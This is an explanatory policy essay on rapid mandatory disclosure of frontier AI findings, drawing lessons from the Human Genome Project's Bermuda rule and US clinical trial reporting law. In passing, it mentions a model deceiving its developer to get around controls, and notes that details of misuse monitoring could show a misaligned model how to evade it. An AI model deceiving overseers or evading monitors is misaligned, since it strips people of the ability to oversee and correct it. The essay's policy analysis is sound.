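# Rapid mandatory disclosure of frontier AI findings: what it would show overseers and what it would leak

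## What a disclosure deadline requires and what can leak

A disclosure deadline requires someone to report information within a fixed time of learning it. Genome laboratories, drug trial sponsors and people who find software flaws have all worked under such rules, and lawmakers have recently begun writing them for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These deadlines are meant to let people outside a company respond to a danger in time, but rivals and attackers may read the same reports.

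Suppose that on a Monday, testers at an AI company give an unreleased model the control software that water utilities use to run their pumps. By evening, with no human help, the model has found a flaw unknown to the software's maker and written a working attack. Who should know by Friday? The maker could repair the flaw. A government agency could warn the utilities and ask whether other companies' models can do the same. Outside specialists could check whether the testers made a mistake, and the public has some claim to know what the company is building. But competitors and people who want to attack a water utility would also want this information.

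### Some terms

The company in the example is a frontier developer, meaning one that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, so they tend to use computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of that state's frontier AI law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A finding is anything the developer learns that a rule might cover, such as an accident, a test result, a level of capability or a new method.

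Monday's finding came from an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations at several stages. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by the independent evaluator METR, lists during training, before deployment and after deployment as examples of when they must happen. A worrying result can therefore arrive long before customers see the model.

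In the meantime the company's own staff may be using the model. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary differently, looking at whether a model does privileged work such as AI research or maintaining the training systems, even if outsiders can also use it. Internal use can last a long time before the public learns of the model. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with abilities useful for cyberattacks, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

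Any such model depends on its weights and on algorithmic secrets. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them and the necessary hardware can run it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training or running AI models more effective. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reports that a growing share of these methods goes unpublished for commercial reasons. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can lock weights away on a few servers, while methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can be explained in a short conversation. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every later model, but only if the thief also has the computers, data and engineers to use it. A report to an agency can easily leave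 out the weights, but removing every trace of the method is harder.

### The five parts of a rule

Suppose the law in the Monday example applies when an evaluation shows that a model can attack critical infrastructure without human help. Within four days, the developer must send the national AI agency the result and a description of the test, or pay a fine of up to $1 million. The evaluation result is the trigger, which starts the duty to report. Four days is the deadline, the agency is the recipient, the result and description are the content, and the fine is the penalty. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use a longer list of seven dimensions, which also covers the reporter's anonymity and what the recipient does afterwards, but the shorter list is enough to show how much each choice matters.

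If the law applied only when an AI model had caused harm, the company would not have to report anything on Friday, because no harm has happened yet. Wei and Heim sort events into four levels: a hazard is a flaw in the system, a situation is that flaw meeting the outside world, a near miss could have done harm, and a harm event did. Monday's finding is a hazard, the lowest level. SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents", which cover deaths, injuries and other serious harms, along with a model that deceives its developer to get around controls outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Monday's finding would fall outside that list too, because it is a dangerous ability that has hurt no one. Yet the legislature justified timely reporting by saying that government should be able to respond when threatening capabilities emerge, so the trigger is narrower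 than the reason for it. A large developer might still have to mention the result in its periodic summary of internal risks.

The wording of a trigger can also change when a deadline falls. SB 53 counts from "discovering" an incident but does not define the word, so the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner advises companies to decide for themselves what it means. In the invented case, there are at least three possible discovery dates: Monday evening, when one tester saw the attack work; Wednesday, when a colleague repeated it; or the following week, when a safety committee accepted the result. A four-day deadline could fall on Friday or well into the week after next. Such gaps do not close quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure still lacked a settled definition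 of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

The deadline affects what the report can contain. By Friday the company knows that the attack worked, but it may not know how often it works, whether the previous model could have done it, or which part of the training produced the ability. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that facts of this sort, such as how many users an incident harmed or whether anyone can remedy it, may fit better in optional fields or follow-up filings. A short deadline without a duty to update rewards guessing. Something other than discovery can also trigger a report. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on internal models whenever their use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Under the 90-day rule alone, Monday's finding might wait until the next quarter.

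Deadlines can also apply to the agency receiving the information. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a scheme in which a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, must evaluate each model before release, but the developer may go ahead if the evaluators do not finish in time. The strength of such a check depends on the evaluators' staffing. Rapid disclosure also depends on staffing, because a report that arrives on a Friday afternoon is of little use if nobody at the agency can understand it.

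The choice of recipient depends on who can act on the finding and who can keep it secure. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) ask for four qualities in a government recipient: information security, technical competence, the authority and resources to act, and independence. The maker of the pump software has few of these qualities, but it is the only party that can repair the software. If the law named the public as recipient, the maker would learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers. A rule can also give recipients different amounts of detail about the same finding (tiered disclosure), or send the finding first to those who can fix the problem and to the public after a set time (coordinated disclosure).

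What a disclosure can leak depends on both what it contains and who receives it. Kolt and colleagues propose that incident reports describe the hazardous behaviour but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies the same principle to research evidence in a four-level ladder. At one level, researchers share materials with vetted people who can repeat the work. At another, they register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or a defence exists. In the case of the pumps, a developer might send one sentence to the public, the test conditions to the agency and the attack code only to the software's maker.

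A penalty for late disclosure can discourage testing, because a company that never runs an evaluation has nothing to report. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may put some developers off testing rigorously, and they suggest protecting companies from liability that arises out of their reports. Wei and Heim find a similar conflict in other industries, where systems for learning from mistakes and systems for punishing them tend to need opposite designs, and few manage both. A fine for late reporting may be compatible with learning if the company is not penalized for the finding itself. A rule that also required developers to run certain evaluations would stop them from avoiding disclosure by skipping those tests, but it would involve much more regulation.

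### Five things a disclosure can give away

Whatever the rule, a report on the water-pump finding could reveal any of the following.

- A method: the report describes the training technique behind the new ability, and a rival copies it.
- The fact that something is possible: one sentence confirms that a model can do this unaided, and other teams stop doubting and start trying.
- How far ahead a developer is: the date and the score tell competitors how much ground they have to make up.
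- An unfixed weakness: the report names the pump software before its maker has repaired it.
- The contents of a test: the report prints the tasks, and the next developer trains on them, so that a good or bad score no longer means much.

The first of these is what companies usually mean by trade secrets, and the stakes are large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. But a report can leak useful information without describing any method. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes the "data hazard" of a blueprint from the "idea hazard" of a general idea, and observes that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb made it more likely that someone else would try to build one. A capable imitator can work out the details. Redaction, the standard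 remedy for trade secrets, does little here because the sentence the overseer most needs also shows a rival what to investigate.

News of a developer's lead can also do harm by spurring its competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that the share of computing power a company gives to its internal models could alert competitors to a new training run well before release, and that a visible jump might push them to speed up their own AI research. Disclosing weaknesses may expose the company's own defences as much as the pump software. Charnock and colleagues also think a developer can describe how it trains a model to behave well without exposing much, but that details of the monitoring that catches misuse could show an attacker, or a misaligned model, how to evade it. Besides spoiling scores, disclosing test contents can help someone choose an attack by revealing which ones evaluators consider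 most worrying. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

These leaks benefit two different groups. Competitive leakage is the advantage a rival gains from a disclosure. Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI ability to more actors, including dangerous ones. A training shortcut that reaches a careful competitor is mostly competitive leakage, while working attack code that reaches a criminal is mostly capability diffusion. A company lobbying against a disclosure rule has a strong incentive to describe competitive leakage as capability diffusion.

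### The case for telling and the case for keeping quiet

The main argument for mandatory disclosure is hard to dispute, since an agency cannot warn a water utility about an attack it has never heard of. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and officials have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and evaluate their most advanced models, particularly models used internally. Most of what outsiders know is what companies have chosen to tell them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's written policy on telling governments about dangerous capabilities and criticizes it for relying on "may" and "aim to". Disclosure has also been lax in practice. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing its safety results, so outsiders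 could not initially tell whether the company had tested it for dangers at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety document.

Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public should hear of a capability soon after a company notices it, to have more time to prepare. If other developers will reach the same ability in six months, the utilities have six months to harden their pumps. Waiting until the product launch to report the capability may use up most of that time.

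However, a company can delay a disclosure but cannot undo one, which favours waiting when the consequences are unclear. Keeping the report confidential helps only as far as the recipient can protect it, and Kolt and colleagues list both interception by malicious actors and misuse by the intended recipients among the risks. An agency that gathered every frontier developer's dangerous findings would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

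Defenders of openness point to computer security, where companies long raised the same fears about innovation and trade secrets. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that the field became more transparent anyway and that this does not appear to have crippled the industry. For the Monday finding, this precedent supports telling the pump software's maker about the flaw quickly, because the maker can issue a repair. It gives much less support for publishing how to train the model, because the model's general ability to find such flaws has no comparable repair, and publishing how to produce that ability would help attackers for as long as unrepaired software exists.

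Secrecy also protects less than its advocates tend to assume. In testimony to the US Senate on Chinese AI companies, Toner (2026) pointed to their own innovation as well as to computer intrusions, insiders and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A disclosure rule is responsible only for what it leaks beyond what would have become known by then anyway. The size of that extra leak depends heavily on the finding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that some methods give their owner an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay uniquely valuable for years, and the same four-day deadline would cover both.

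## The Human Genome Project's 24-hour rule

In February 1996, about fifty scientists and research funders met at a hotel in Bermuda and agreed on the Bermuda rule, under which laboratories would put human DNA sequences online for anyone to see within about a day of producing them. Most of them worked on the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort from 1990 to 2003 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Biologists at the time usually released data when they published a paper about it, and since 1992 the project's US funders had asked for release within six months.

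### What the meeting agreed

Sequencing machines could read only about 500 letters at a time, so laboratories broke DNA into overlapping fragments, read them and used software to join them into longer stretches called assemblies. In the meeting's last session, John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England wrote a rule on a whiteboard while Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis led the discussion. Under the rule, large sequencing centres would automatically post every assembly longer than 1,000 letters on their websites, "preferably daily", and would send finished sequence to the public databases immediately.

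*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to research on the worm *C. elegans*. Sulston and Waterston had worked on its DNA in a community of laboratories that shared results long before publication. The 1,000-letter threshold also came from the worm research, where researchers thought this was the shortest assembly likely to be accurate.

The figure of 24 hours is a simplification. The official text, the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO)'s *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting*, calls for release "as soon as possible" and adds that some centres would release assemblies daily. Later accounts, such as yourgenome's *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?*, state a flat 24-hour requirement. Practice was looser than either version. In 1997 technical problems limited some centres to quarterly releases,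 and Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that laboratories hardly ever managed to release data daily, especially before 1998.

A laboratory had to release its raw data but not its interpretation of them. Sulston and his colleague David Bentley called the rapid posting "a prerelease, for people to use if they want to". The laboratory could still work out what a gene did and publish that when it was ready.

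### Why they wanted it so fast

Laboratories in several countries were sequencing the same genome, and two that unknowingly sequenced the same region would waste a lot of money. Journals were too slow to prevent this. Each centre could follow the others' progress through daily posting and a public register of who planned to sequence what.

The rule also let funders see which centres were behind. At later meetings the centres had to compare how much sequence they had promised with how much they had released. One delegate in 1996 objected that many colleagues were uncomfortable "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would notice when the past two weeks' work had gone wrong, but that visibility gave funders a good reason to adopt the rule.

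Patents were the other worry. In 1991 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the project's main American funder, applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments, with little idea of what most of the genes did. The NIH dropped the attempt in 1994, but several companies were filing similar claims. A patent has to cover something new and not obvious, so putting a bare sequence online spoils later claims to it. From 1994 the drug company Merck paid Waterston's laboratory to publish gene fragments within 48 hours, because it feared that other companies' broad patents would obstruct its own research.

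The rule blocked fewer patents than people often suppose. US law gave inventors a year after publication to file, and anyone who discovered a gene's function could still try to patent that discovery. Many other countries had no grace period, so overnight release could rule out a patent there, even on real work. This difference explains much of the resistance from outside the United States and Britain.

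### Who enforced it and who resisted

The scientists in Bermuda voted as individuals, and few had the authority to bind anyone, but their funders did. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for the Sanger Centre's human sequencing, made the principles a condition of its grants in 1996. The NIH put a version into its own sequencing grants on April 9, about six weeks after the meeting. Together, the two funders paid for 90 percent of the project's human sequencing. The NIH could not forbid patents outright, because a 1980 law, the Bayh-Dole Act, gave grant holders the first right to patent their inventions. Instead, the NIH warned grant holders against patenting raw sequence and said it would watch for attempts.

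In 1997 the centres added an incentive to release data. According to HUGO, a centre could reserve regions of the genome only up to about three times the sequence it had released the year before, so a laboratory that withheld its data would lose its claim to future work.

Germany's policy clashed most openly with the rule. Its research ministry had set up a database where laboratories could keep new data confidential for up to six months, and a group of German drug companies then had three months of privileged access. In March 1997 the heads of the two US genome programmes wrote to the ministry that a country with such a policy was not really taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing group, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly DM20 million unless he could publish immediately. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories,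 and it later said it could not trace any patent to the earlier policy. Japan received a similar letter in March 1998, after that year's meeting, and its funding agency let scientists comply without writing a new rule.

Other opponents cared more about errors than patents. Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, favoured open data and did not want to patent sequences, but he boycotted the meeting. He thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was running properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a nonprofit sequencing institute in Maryland, argued in *Science* that nightly release might suit some centres but that the project should not impose it on all of them. The project partly addressed this objection by labelling data as finished or unfinished. Finished sequence had to contain at most one error in 10,000 letters, and people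 used unfinished sequence at their own risk.

### What Celera took

In May 1998 Venter and Adams became the project's competitors. Their new company, Celera Genomics, planned to sequence the human genome sooner and more cheaply, and to sell access to the result. It offered to release data every three months. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* recounts that when the public project complained that this fell short of the Bermuda standard, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". Celera never made the quarterly releases, but it could still download the public project's data on the same terms as everyone else.

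Both sides published draft genomes in February 2001. Celera's paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), states that the company cut the public data into 550-letter segments and combined them with its own data. An argument followed over how much Celera's draft depended on those segments.

The two groups had used different methods. The public project first divided the genome into pieces of about 170,000 letters, whose positions it knew, and then sequenced each piece separately. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and relied on software to reassemble it. Celera's method requires much less preparation, but human DNA is full of near-identical repeats, which can lead the software to join fragments that belong far apart.

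In March 2002, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, published a critique titled *On the sequencing of the human genome*. They pointed out that each segment Celera cut from a public assembly overlapped the next by exactly half. Fragments in real sequencing fall at random and leave gaps, but evenly overlapping segments leave none, so software can easily put them back together. The public assembly might therefore have passed through Celera's software more or less intact. To test this, they cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 both at random and into evenly overlapping segments, then reassembled it each way.

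Two weeks later Celera replied in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. Myers, Sutton and colleagues objected that the company had cut up 677,708 separate stretches of public sequence, not the assembled public genome. Most of this sequence was rough draft containing errors, so Celera's software had to accept imperfect matches between segments. Chromosome 22 is also only about 1 percent of the genome, and the whole genome contains about a hundred times as many copies of each repeat. The team reran the test, adding these complications one at a time. For each length in the table, half of the reassembled sequence lies in unbroken stretches at least that long.

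| Who ran the test | What the software had to reassemble | Length in letters |
|---|---|---|
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, evenly spaced segments | 421,000 |
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, the same amount of random segments | about 2,000 |
| Waterston and colleagues | Chromosome 22, 2.5 times as many random segments | 11,000 |
| Myers and colleagues | Chromosome 22, evenly spaced, exact matches only | 2,488,500 |
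| Myers and colleagues | The same, accepting 94 percent matches | 256,000 |
| Myers and colleagues | Chromosome 22 mixed in with all the public data | 20,400 |
| Myers and colleagues | All the public data | 6,800 |

The critics were right that evenly spaced segments carry hidden information about the original, but messy data destroy much of it, as Celera argued. (The last figure is low partly because most of the public data started out in stretches of only 6,000 to 8,000 letters.) But Celera also used public information directly. It used the public project's maps to help place its sequence on the chromosomes. For the version used in its biological analysis, it sorted its own fragments by the public pieces they matched. Myers and colleagues concede that neither of Celera's assemblies used its method in a completely pure form, though they maintain that its own data determined the order of the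 sequence. Celera's result was more than a copy, since half of it lay in linked stretches of over 3.5 million letters, compared with under 0.3 million for the public draft.

A later experiment gives a better idea of the extra leak. In December 2001, ten months after the two papers, Celera assembled the genome again from its own fragments and a small set of public markers. Istrail, Sutton and colleagues compared this assembly with the nearly complete public sequence of 2003 in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*. Celera's new assembly covered 92.7 percent of the public sequence and put 97 percent in the right order, but its unbroken stretches were only about a quarter as long as those in the version Celera had analyzed in 2001. The comparison is rough because Celera had improved its software in the meantime, and most of the researchers making the comparison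 had worked for Celera. Still, it suggests that Celera could sequence a genome without the public data, which gave it a more continuous sequence and perhaps saved it some months.

Waterston and colleagues argued that Celera relied heavily on their data, and concluded that this proved the value of releasing it: "When speed truly matters, openness is the answer." They saw a competitor's progress as part of the benefit because the project was meant to get a genome to scientists quickly. The patents that people had feared turned out to be few. Maxson Jones and colleagues count only 15 DNA patents that Venter received from human sequencing, most of them from his time at the nonprofit institute.

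### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera's database also created a natural experiment, because between 2001 and 2003 some genes were available only on Celera's terms while others were free to everyone. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the two groups to see whether Celera's terms affected later research.

Celera was first to sequence 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes. Anyone could look at these sequences from 2001, but companies had to pay substantial fees for the data and negotiate a licence for any product they developed from it. Each gene became free once the public project had sequenced it too, which everyone knew would happen by 2003. By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 publications linking it to a disease or another trait, compared with 2.1 for genes that the public project sequenced that same year. Diagnostic tests made use of about 3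 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

The public project might have reached the most interesting genes first, which could also explain these gaps. Williams therefore compared the same genes before and after they became free, and separately compared Celera genes that stayed restricted for longer with those freed sooner. The second comparison is fairer because, among Celera genes, a gene's apparent promise did not predict when the public project would reach it. Across the various tests, Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

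The restriction lasted two years at most and had a known end date, yet its effect was still visible in 2009. The sequences were never secret in the ordinary sense, however, so Williams's study measures the effect of fees and licences more than that of secrecy. Because it compares free data with restricted data, it also doesn't show whether releasing free data overnight is better than releasing it after six months. Maxson Jones and colleagues cite it as evidence for the daily-sharing framework, which goes further than the study's design allows. Williams also does not count the possible benefit of Celera's entry. The public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003 after the company appeared, and if the race got the whole genome finished earlier, that gain could outweigh the loss on 1,682 genes.

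### Protecting the people who produce the data

Daily release also meant that a laboratory could spend years sequencing a genome, only for an outsider to download the data and publish the first analysis. Scientists earn jobs and grants through publications, so this could hurt the careers of the laboratory's researchers, particularly junior ones.

In 2000 the NIH's genome institute tried to divide publication rights between the laboratories that produced a sequence and outside researchers. The laboratories kept the right to publish the first assembly and broad analysis, while outsiders could publish narrower studies, such as the identification of a particular gene. Scientists at a 2001 conference debated a question this arrangement raised, which was how someone could have a claim to a paper they had not yet written.

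The Wellcome Trust called a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in 2003 to settle the matter, partly because of Celera's use of the public data. The participants said that producers should release data rapidly, before publication and without restrictions, but no longer insisted that they do so within a day. They also said that users should credit the producers properly, and that funders should pay for the databases and support the system. These duties applied to "community resource projects", whose main purpose is to create data for others to use. A meeting in Toronto in 2009 extended early release to more kinds of genetic and protein data.

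These corrections kept the data public and relied on professional etiquette to protect the people who had produced it. Outsiders who ignored that etiquette usually faced no formal penalty. Etiquette could work among scientists who review one another's papers and grant applications, but a commercial competitor has much less to lose from their disapproval.

### A literal translation to AI

No AI proposal appears to use the Bermuda name, so a literal AI version of the rule has to be constructed. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, has a plan with similarly short deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would share information about AI security incidents within set periods, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. Unlike the Bermuda rule, which covered a laboratory's ordinary output, the plan covers things that go wrong.

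An AI company would first have to decide what counts as an assembly. The unit should come straight out of the machines, make sense before anyone interprets it, and be large enough that it is probably right. One candidate is a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training. Posting checkpoints every night would make the model itself public, and overseers would learn little from them without running their own tests. Records of training experiments would be more informative, but they contain many algorithmic secrets.

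A completed evaluation is probably the best fit. The developer would post the score and test conditions on the night the run ended, mark them as unfinished, and publish its interpretation later. A minimum number of repeated runs could replace the 1,000-letter threshold. Olson's objection would apply with more force than it did to DNA, because a fault in the testing software can look exactly like a model's inability to do the task, and a false low score might reassure people who ought to be worried.

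The second difficulty is finding a funder to enforce the rule. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust could insist on it because they paid for nearly everything, and Germany gave way because its scientists badly wanted to stay in the project. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers, who have no obvious interest in giving the results to competitors. A government could attach a Bermuda condition to research grants or to free time on public supercomputers, but this would mostly reach universities. The Bermuda rule never bound Celera, the organisation in the genome story most like a frontier developer. Binding such a company would take a law or a condition on government contracts, as would the broader idea of publishing nearly all AI research.

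Even with an enforcer, AI findings would be much harder to use than DNA data. Every DNA sequence uses the same four letters, and the genome centres agreed on a permitted error rate and planned to check one another's work by exchanging raw data and reassembling it. Two AI evaluations with the same name can differ in the instructions, the tools available to the model and the number of attempts it gets. Outsiders could compare scores from a nightly feed only if the feed had a common format.

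The extra leak would also be larger for AI. The public project always intended to publish the entire genome, so daily release only moved the date forward. An AI company may never intend to publish a training method, and a rule that exposed it could give away years of advantage.

The most serious difference is the risk of misuse. The main abuse people feared in Bermuda was that someone would patent the sequence, but an overnight post about the water-pump flaw could help someone attack a utility. Genomics researchers themselves do not apply the Bermuda rule where publication could hurt someone. As Maxson Jones and colleagues note, privacy and ethical constraints rarely allow researchers to share patients' health records or identifiable genomes, even when they publish the study.

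## Clinical trial results within one year

Unlike the Bermuda rule, a US law on clinical trials binds private companies. Since 2007 it has required the sponsors of many trials (the companies, universities or agencies that start and control them) to post their results on a public website, usually within a year. A drug company may have good reason to keep quiet about a failed trial, whereas genome laboratories rarely had embarrassing results to hide.

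### The failures nobody published

Suppose a company tests a useless drug in twenty trials, each with a one-in-twenty chance of looking like a success by accident. On average, one will. If the company publishes only that trial, doctors may prescribe a drug that does nothing, and other researchers may spend years building on a false result.

Something like this happened with drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) examined the trials behind approvals by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medicines. Before the 2007 law applied, 72 trials had positive results, and all of them were published in journals without a misleading interpretation. Of the 29 other trials, 10 were never published in a journal and 7 were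 published with a misleading interpretation. A doctor who read every article would have seen 79 apparent successes and 12 other results, when the true count was 72 and 29.

Among the trials the law covered, all six without positive results were published in journals, and only one of the articles was misleading. But six trials is a small sample, and the comparison includes only approved drugs. It leaves out drugs that companies abandoned, whose trials are the easiest to hide.

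### What sponsors must post, and when

The duty comes from section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA). The one-year deadline runs from the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement they need for the trial's main outcome. That date is much harder to dispute than the date a company "discovers" an incident under California's SB 53. The deadline applies whether or not the drug worked, and nobody at the company has to decide that a result is serious enough to report.

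The sponsor posts the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry run by the National Library of Medicine, where anyone can read them. The law firm McDermott's 2026 guide, *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, lists the required content as the main and secondary outcomes, the harmful events during the trial and some administrative details. Rivals can learn from these results how well a drug worked, but not how to manufacture it.

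At first, sponsors had to post results only for products the FDA had already approved, which left out most failures. The Final Rule, a regulation that took effect in 2017, extended the duty to unapproved products and set clear criteria for which trials it covers. It generally covers a trial of an FDA-regulated drug or device if the trial has a US site, runs under an FDA research permit, or uses a product exported from the United States. Phase 1 trials, small early safety tests, are exempt. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a federal court ruled in February 2020 that the law also applied to trials from the decade before the rule.

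The law still covers only a small part of medical research. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that it did not cover 93 percent of the 316,342 trials on the registry in September 2019. The study of British universities counted 1,468 trials without posted results more than 395 days after completion, and US law covered four of them.

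Sponsors can also file a certificate that delays posting results by up to two years if the FDA has not yet approved the product or the new use being tested. This keeps a company from having to show rivals its data while it seeks approval. In the 2019 data, 666 trials held such a certificate, or about one in seven of those that had otherwise reached their deadline. Outsiders can still see that the trial exists and that its result is outstanding.

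Another protection for companies makes the rule harder to check. The registry does not publish whether a trial is part of an application for FDA approval, because that is commercially confidential. DeVito and colleagues therefore had to leave out of their count any trial whose coverage under the law depended on this fact.

### Who met the deadline

DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole registry at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019 and wrote software to identify which trials had results due. By the end, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had submitted them on time for 1,722 trials (40.9 percent) and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8 percent). The median time to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the one-year limit. The share submitted on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

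Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, after adjusting for other differences between trials. Experience mattered even more, since the sponsors with the most registered trials had almost twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4 percent reported on time. This suggests that many late sponsors were disorganised rather than secretive. However, once a company's trial was overdue, it was more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, as one would expect if some companies were withholding results on purpose.

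The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, and up to another $10,000 a day if the sponsor has not corrected them within 30 days of a formal notice (both amounts rise with inflation). Because the daily fine depends on that notice, a sponsor can be years late without owing anything. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019, but they could not find any fines. The agency told them in 2018 that it preferred voluntary compliance and concentrated on high-risk trials and repeat offenders. HEC Paris' *Why pharma firms withhold trial results despite regulation* concludes that following the rule was effectively voluntary.

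Enforcement has increased only slightly since then. McDermott counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. The FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* still listed eight notices and no penalties in July 2026. On March 30 of that year, the agency had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. The FDA's analysis found that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry, so about 70 percent had reported something, compared with 64 percent in 2019. However, the two counts used different methods, and the newer one does not separate late results from those reported on time.

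Duchesnay, a Canadian company that tested a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents, illustrates the pace of enforcement. In a preliminary warning in March 2026, the FDA noted that the company was entering results in June 2022 but never completed the submission. The FDA sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

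Late reporting is also common in Europe, where sponsors post only 48 percent of results within the legal time limit (Pkhakadze 2026, *Key Finding*). Even for drugs that won US approval between 2016 and 2024, results took more than a year to appear on average, according to an analysis of 6,763 linked studies (Kaplan 2026, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*). Some sponsors may have had valid reasons for delay.

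Although reporting has been incomplete, Bourveau, Capkun and Wang find in *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results* that FDAAA reduced information asymmetry, the gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know.

### What rivals do with a failure

A hypothetical company is deciding whether to run a $50 million trial of a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working. Success would be worth $300 million, so the expected return is $60 million and the trial is worth running. Halfway through, with $25 million left to spend, the company learns that a rival's drug for the same disease has failed. With one fewer competitor, success might now be worth $400 million. But if both drugs act on the body in the same way, the chance of success might fall to 5 percent. The expected return would then be only $20 million, and the company should stop. If the rival's drug acted differently,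 the chance would stay at 20 percent and the company would have more reason than before to continue.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured which effect is stronger. The study followed 10,639 projects, each pairing a drug with a disease, that entered phase II between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. Krieger calculated how often companies abandoned projects in the six months after another company announced that it was abandoning one, then compared that rate with the rate for similar projects whose developers had received no such news.

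| The abandoned rival project | Change in the rate at which others gave up |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | 109 percent higher |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 17 percent higher |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change |

An average project had a 1.2 percent chance of ending in any quarter, so even when that chance doubled, most projects continued. Companies already in phase III, the last and largest stage before approval, showed no significant reaction to phase II failures, presumably because they had better evidence of their own.

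Krieger gives an example from cancer research. In 2018 the drug company Incyte announced that epacadostat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained by buying a company for $1.25 billion.

Krieger estimates that without this kind of learning, companies would have run 3.7 percent more phase II research, spending more than $2 billion that instead went to other uses. But the study covers all announced terminations, and companies disclosed most of them in press releases, financial filings and lists of current projects. Rivals would have learned of many of them without any law on trial results, so the estimate does not measure the extra leak from FDAAA.

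The law probably matters more for projects that end without an announcement. Among the projects Krieger could follow for long enough, companies officially ended 37 percent and moved 20 percent into phase III. The other 43 percent stayed in phase II for eight years without either outcome. A results deadline could reveal what happened in many of those trials.

*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024) examines the effects of the 2007 law. Before it passed, companies might know that a rival's trial had started or stopped, but they lacked detailed results. Afterward, companies suspended more of their ongoing projects and started fewer new ones. This appears to be mainly because they learned from other companies' failures, and the effect was stronger at companies short of money.

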